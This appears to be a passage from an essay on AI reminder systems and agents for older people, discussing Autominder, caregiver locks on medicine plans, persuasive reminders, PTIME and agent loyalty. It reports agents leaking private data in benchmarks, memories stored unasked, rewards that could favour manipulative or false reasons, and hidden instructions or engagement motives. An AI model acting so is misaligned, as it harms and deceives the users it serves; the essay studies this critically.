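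To make the picture of her fairer, the researchers gave the model more information, including her usual routine and the community's calendar of events. The summary then included a nap on an afternoon when she had been at the doctor's. She wrote to her son to correct it, adding that perhaps the summary should just say she had woken up alive. He took this as a joke, but a summary that simple would have met the need they had both described at the start, for him to know each morning that she was all right.

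She deleted only ten sentences, on three of the 90 days. She may have had little to hide or found checking a chore, and the evidence from one family is not enough to tell which. Sending the summary by default is also riskier for someone with dementia, who may forget to read it in time. *A Glimpse, Not a Gaze* (Li, Katsuragawa and Wallace, 2026) describes a planned test of a less detailed alternative, in which parents and adult children judge whether they would share abstract AI-generated sketches of their day.

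### Assistants that remember and read

Pollack returned to surveillance in a talk at Dartmouth in April 2025. Asked what worried her most about AI, she named its potential use by authoritarian governments, according to The Dartmouth's *Former Cornell president Martha Pollack ’79 urges universities to embrace artificial intelligence* (2025). "That's what keeps me up at night," she said. This danger differs from that of family members learning too much about an older relative, and the article doesn't report her connecting the two. She also said that the internet "acts as a massive sensor", which describes how current AI assistants can learn about someone's life without switches installed on their cupboards.

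*PersistBench* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all keep information about a user from one conversation to the next. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash and Wu (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without a request from the user. About 28 percent contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 percent contained psychological insights about the user. Most were faithful to what users had said, so the main concern is how much ChatGPT stored without being asked.

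Some users protect themselves by withholding or disguising information, according to *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025). This would be hard for someone with a failing memory, who may not recall what she has told the assistant. She may also benefit most from an assistant that remembers for her.

AI agents, which act for a person as well as answer questions, may also read her email and calendar. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a medical appointment. The agent may need to give the clinic her medical history, but it should not share her financial information. Researchers call this standard contextual integrity, which means that information should go only where the norms of the setting allow. The people who told Intel they would share their medicine records with a daughter but not a doctor were making a similar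 distinction.

Agents often fail to respect privacy. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on tasks that gave them opportunities to disclose too much. Some agents picked up private items next to the ones they needed, or sent information to the wrong person. Twelve of the 15 leaked information in more than half of the scenarios.

*AgentCIScope* (2026) reports similar results for 12 agents on 936 tasks, with leakage rates between 32.5 and 94.4 percent. The agents were much better at protecting obviously secret information. On average, they leaked credit-card details 17.1 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for booking details and 84.7 percent for personal preferences. They leaked more from calendars than from any other source.

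Neither test was about older adults, but the finding on calendars matters for them. Autominder's client plan was a kind of calendar, and it included medicine and trips to the toilet. A user could keep these details private from a modern agent by leaving them out of her calendar, but then the agent could not use the calendar to remind her about them.

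## Who controls the daily plan, and whom an assistant serves

People can keep medicine out of a calendar only if they control what goes into it. Autominder's users had less control, because a caregiver drew up the client plan. How much that matters depends on whether the technology is meant to give people independence or autonomy.

In her testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, Pollack linked autonomy with staying at home, and the two often go together. People at home usually choose when they eat and who visits, while nursing home staff may decide both for residents. Someone who has to leave home because she forgets her pills therefore loses control over many decisions that have nothing to do with pills.

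Someone can have autonomy while needing a lot of help, or lack it while needing none. A woman who dresses, eats and takes her medicine alone, each at a time her son typed into a computer, is independent but may have very little autonomy. In *Intelligent Technology for an Aging Population*, Pollack (2005) writes that some systems could give residents of care facilities more "independence", which is a more accurate word than "autonomy" for what reminders provide.

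Researchers still disagree about how these devices affect autonomy. *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* (2025), an interview study with people with dementia and family caregivers, notes that promoters expect the technology to increase it. Critics ask whether the technology might limit people's freedom to make decisions and create new dependencies.

### Who writes the client plan

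In 2002, Pollack wrote that the caregiver constructs the daily plan, "possibly in consultation with the client". A year later, Pollack and colleagues dropped the word "possibly". Neither paper explains what should happen if the caregiver and client disagree.

The caregiver builds the plan from a library of ready-made pieces. The breakfast piece, for example, has three steps: going to the kitchen, making breakfast and eating it. The caregiver might then require the first step to begin by 7:00 and the last to end by 8:30, and add medicine within an hour of the meal. The medical limit may come from a doctor, but the 7:00 start is the caregiver's decision about how someone else should spend her morning. If she likes to sleep until nine, the program will treat her as late every day.

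The user and her caregiver can both change the plan later. In one of Pollack's examples, the user has to take medicine at home between 14:00 and 15:00, and then adds a bridge game elsewhere at 14:30. The Plan Manager moves the medicine to before she leaves, so the treatment fits around what she wants to do. But if the game is cancelled, the program keeps the 14:30 deadline, because it can tighten time limits but not loosen them. This leaves her with a tighter deadline than either she or her caregiver chose. The researchers knew about this flaw and left it for later work.

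The software allowed any change to the plan, but according to a footnote in both papers, later versions would need "security mechanisms", which might let the user change social engagements but not plans to take medicine. Such mechanisms usually protect a system from outsiders, but these would restrict the person the plan is for.

### A user who wants to skip a dose

In her testimony, Pollack used the example of Claire, a forgetful 80-year-old with diabetes who takes antibiotics with breakfast and dinner. Suppose the antibiotic upsets Claire's stomach, and she wants to skip tonight's dose because she is going out to play bridge.

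Without a lock, she can delete the dose. The Plan Manager then recalculates, and she gets no reminder. Because a deleted activity has no deadline, the program doesn't record a missed dose, and her daughter may never find out.

With a lock, the program blocks the deletion and reminds Claire at dinner. She can still ignore the reminder, since Autominder cannot make her take a pill. But once the time limit passes, the program records a missed step, and Pollack says it would make that record available to the caregiver "if appropriate". The lock therefore controls the reminders and the record, and gives her daughter a chance to pressure her.

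There are good reasons to want a lock on an activity in Claire's plan. Claire may believe that she has already taken tonight's pill, or forget that her doctor told her to finish the course. She may delete all the remaining doses when she means to delete one. Her daughter may have agreed to Claire living alone only because she trusts the plan. If the alternative is a care home where a nurse hands out the pills, locking one activity could protect more of Claire's freedom than it takes away.

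But an adult who understands her treatment may refuse it, and using a reminder program shouldn't take away that right. Claire may also have information that isn't in the plan. Her upset stomach could be a side effect that her doctor would want to hear about, or the doctor may have called that afternoon to stop the drug, yet the lock works the same way in all these cases.

It would also be easy to get around. In the versions without sensors, Claire could stop the reminders by tapping the screen to say she had taken the pill, much as some people in Honeywell's study opened their pill containers to prevent telephone calls. Her daughter and her doctor would then have a false record, which is more dangerous than a missing entry.

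The strength of these arguments depends on Claire's capacity, meaning her ability to understand this particular decision, weigh it and express a choice. She might be unable to manage her bank account but still able to explain why she would rather not feel sick tonight. In that case, the program can tell her what the antibiotic is for, but it should then let her skip the dose. If she no longer knows what the pills are for and cannot understand an explanation, someone else has to decide, and a lock may be gentler than a relative standing over her at dinner.

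Many of Autominder's intended users would fall in between, since Pollack designed it for mild to moderate impairment. Their understanding may also be better in the morning than in the evening. The footnote's example doesn't account for these differences because it sorts activities by type. It would prevent a user from cancelling a vitamin tablet but let a confused user cancel the weekly lunch that is her only company.

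A better design would let Claire skip one dose, ask her why, and keep the rest of the course in the plan. It could also tell a nurse or someone else she has chosen. This would leave tonight's decision with her and give someone a chance to correct a mistake before breakfast. Claire could also ask for a lock while her memory is still fairly good, which would make it an exercise of her autonomy. But if she objected to it later, somebody would have to judge whether she understood what she was objecting to.

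### Reasons that come with reminders

Pollack and colleagues also planned to have Autominder give reasons for its reminders, but they had not finished this feature by 2003. When reminding a user to take medicine, the program might add that by taking it now, "you will not have to do it in the middle of your show". The team hypothesised that people would follow their plans more closely if they knew the reason for a reminder.

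The reason is true, and it gives the user something to disagree with, since she may not plan to watch the show tonight. But it is meant to raise compliance, and it explains only the timing. The program was to draw its reasons from the client plan, the preferences of the user and caregiver, and its rules for scheduling reminders. These sources would not necessarily include what might happen if Claire skipped the antibiotic, which is what she most needs to know.

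Weber and Pollack (2007), in *Effective Interaction Strategies for Adaptive Reminding*, are more open about persuasion. They write that a reminder alone may not be enough to "convince the user". For instance, a woman might be more likely to start her 15-minute exercise routine if the program mentions that her favourite show begins in 20 minutes. They wanted the program to learn which reasons work for which tasks. One method they proposed extends the reinforcement learning of Rudary and colleagues and uses completed activities as the reward.

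They treat a completed task as a sign that the program has performed "to the liking of the user", which is a problem because someone who exercises only to stop the reminders would count as pleased. A program with this reward learns to favour whatever gets the task done, whether or not it helps the user decide. The risk is small when the program can only choose among a few true remarks about television. It would be much larger with a modern language model, which can generate any reason, including a frightening or false one.

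Weber and Pollack also suggested asking users directly what kinds of reminders they prefer. This would partly avoid the problem, because a user could say she dislikes a reason even though it works on her.

### Helping caregivers or replacing them

Pollack's statement that technology "will never and should never replace human caregiving" is both a prediction and a moral claim. The prediction is weaker because it depends on what care providers do to save money. Pollack herself had argued in 2002 that there would be too few younger people to give older people all the help they need. The Pennsylvania Gazette predicted that robots like Pearl would "ease staffing crunches" in institutions.

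Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) argues that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that economic pressure would lead institutions to use them in place of staff. Even a robot that only cleans floors could deprive a resident of her daily chat with the cleaner. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Amanda and Noel Sharkey also worry about reduced human contact, and about robots that restrict people's freedom to keep them safe, but they accept that robots could make some older people less dependent on others.

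The published record of Pollack's hearing supports the economic part of this criticism. Lydia Lundberg's company, Elite Care, included a grant application that gave reducing labour costs as an aim of its monitoring system. In a supporting letter, The Arc, an organisation for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, said staff accounted for about 75 percent of the cost of services. It hoped the technology would allow "fewer staff to support people" and let providers pay the remaining staff better.

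The best reply is that people rarely value human contact for the reminders it brings. Claire may prefer to have a machine remind her to use the toilet, and her daughter may enjoy their telephone calls more if she no longer has to ask about pills. Someone who sees nobody between Monday and Thursday would realistically have no help on Tuesday without a machine. The staff at Longwood, where the researchers tested Pearl, suggested ways the technology could help them too.

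This answers the critics only if staff spend the time saved with residents. A home that buys reminder systems can offer more company if it keeps its staff, but will offer less if it cuts a shift. Pollack's principle would therefore need some commitment on staffing, which she did not propose to the senators.

Designers have often said little about such matters. In *Ethical Design of Intelligent Assistive Technologies for Dementia*, Ienca, Wangmo and colleagues (2018) found that the designers of 67 percent of the systems they reviewed had not explicitly considered ethics. By that standard, a project that listed overreliance among its design concerns was doing better than most. But the count measures what designers wrote down, and a footnote about locks would be little evidence of how the finished system treats its users. *Emerging Issues of Intelligent Assistive Technology Use Among People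 With Dementia* (2020) calls for attention to ethics both during design and after release.

### From reminding to acting

Autominder left every action to its user. In the same period, Pollack also worked on an assistant that could act on behalf of busy office workers. *A Personalized Time Management Assistant* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2005) describes this assistant, PTIME, which arranges meetings and manages a calendar. PTIME's reminder component built on Autominder, and its developers adapted the learning method that Rudary, Singh and Pollack had tried for reminders.

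PTIME was to have "adjustable autonomy", which here means the software's freedom to act without asking. When someone requested a meeting, the program had five choices:

- reject the request
- accept it and ignore any conflicts for the time being
- accept it and rearrange the calendar to remove the conflicts
- interrupt the user and ask
- wait until the user was free to discuss it

Whether PTIME should decide by itself or ask the user first would depend on things like the importance of the meeting, the number of conflicts, and what the user was doing. Berry and colleagues expected people to let PTIME decide more as they came to trust it, though probably never everything. They planned to have it learn partly from what users did afterwards, such as undoing a decision. Users could also tell it that they wished it had asked first.

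A program that learns from the decisions its user reverses works well for someone who checks her calendar. But a person with a failing memory may not notice that the program has turned down a lunch invitation, and the program could easily treat her silence as approval.

PTIME was also meant to give its users much more control than Autominder's users had. Berry and colleagues describe busy workers as "fiercely protective of their time" and let them decide how much to hand over. Under the proposed lock, an older person would have less control over her own plan than her caregiver. Her impairment justifies part of this difference, but many older people are just as protective of their time. Autominder could have let the user control everything at first and transferred particular decisions only as she needed help with them.

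*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study by Google DeepMind researchers and others, defines these assistants as agents that people can talk to in ordinary language and that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. Autominder did some of the planning but did not carry out actions for the user. The study's reference list has no entry under Pollack, so its overlap with her concerns is not evidence that she influenced it.

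The difference between prompting and acting matters most when something goes wrong. If Autominder wrongly reminds Claire to cancel her doctor's appointment, she may realise the mistake before she calls the clinic. If an AI agent cancels the appointment itself, the clinic may give the slot to someone else within minutes. A message mistakenly telling Claire's daughter that Claire has skipped a dose is even harder to take back.

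Agents should therefore need clearer permission for actions that are hard to reverse. An agent could freely draft an email or suggest a new time, but it should ask before sending or canceling anything. Claire might approve a cancellation without remembering what the appointment was for, so the agent would have to remind her first. For the most serious decisions, it might also need a second person's agreement, which would again give her caregiver power over her plan.

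### Whose side the agent is on

Suppose Claire's daughter pays for an AI agent and sets it up, a company runs it, and a pharmacy advertises through it. If Claire says she wants to skip her antibiotic, the daughter, the company and the pharmacy may each want the agent to respond differently.

Gabriel and colleagues argue that a good assistant should balance the claims of the user, the developer and society. For example, it should not favour the developer at the user's expense, or limit the user's freedom too much for a collective goal. They don't treat caregivers as a separate party, though a caregiver may give the assistant instructions about someone else's life. They recognise that a person's wishes can conflict with her long-term health, and they expect guidance on this to come from users and from principles that society chooses. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell the assistant what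 to do about a dose of medicine due tonight.

Legal writers have compared AI agents to human agents, who owe loyalty to the person they act for, called the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the principal except where this would break the law. It warns that a company could give its agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's. A loyal agent would probably let Claire skip the dose and keep it private if she is the principal, but report it if her daughter is. Loyalty alone does not determine which of them the agent should serve.

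*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that conversational AI currently has no such duty of loyalty, so an assistant could put an advertiser ahead of its user without telling her. It proposes that assistants should act in the user's best interests and disclose conflicts, remove them, or refuse the task. But it also compares the assistant to a parent acting for a child. A parent may overrule a child for her own good, and an assistant that treated Claire this way could lock her medicine plan after all. The duty to disclose is safer. Claire should know beforehand if the assistant reports to her daughter, whatever it does about the dose.

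The company has its own interest in how much Claire uses the agent. If it profits from frequent use, it has a reason to encourage the overreliance that Pollack's group tried to avoid. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that users cannot reliably tell whether a response is meant to serve them or to keep them engaged for the developer's benefit. It also calls satisfaction an imperfect measure of users' interests.

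The paper recommends separating the teams that work on engagement from those that train the system and decide when it should intervene. This could reduce the company's conflict of interest with Claire, but it would not resolve a disagreement between Claire and her daughter. The designers would still have to decide who can change the plan, who can see the changes, and how Claire can object.
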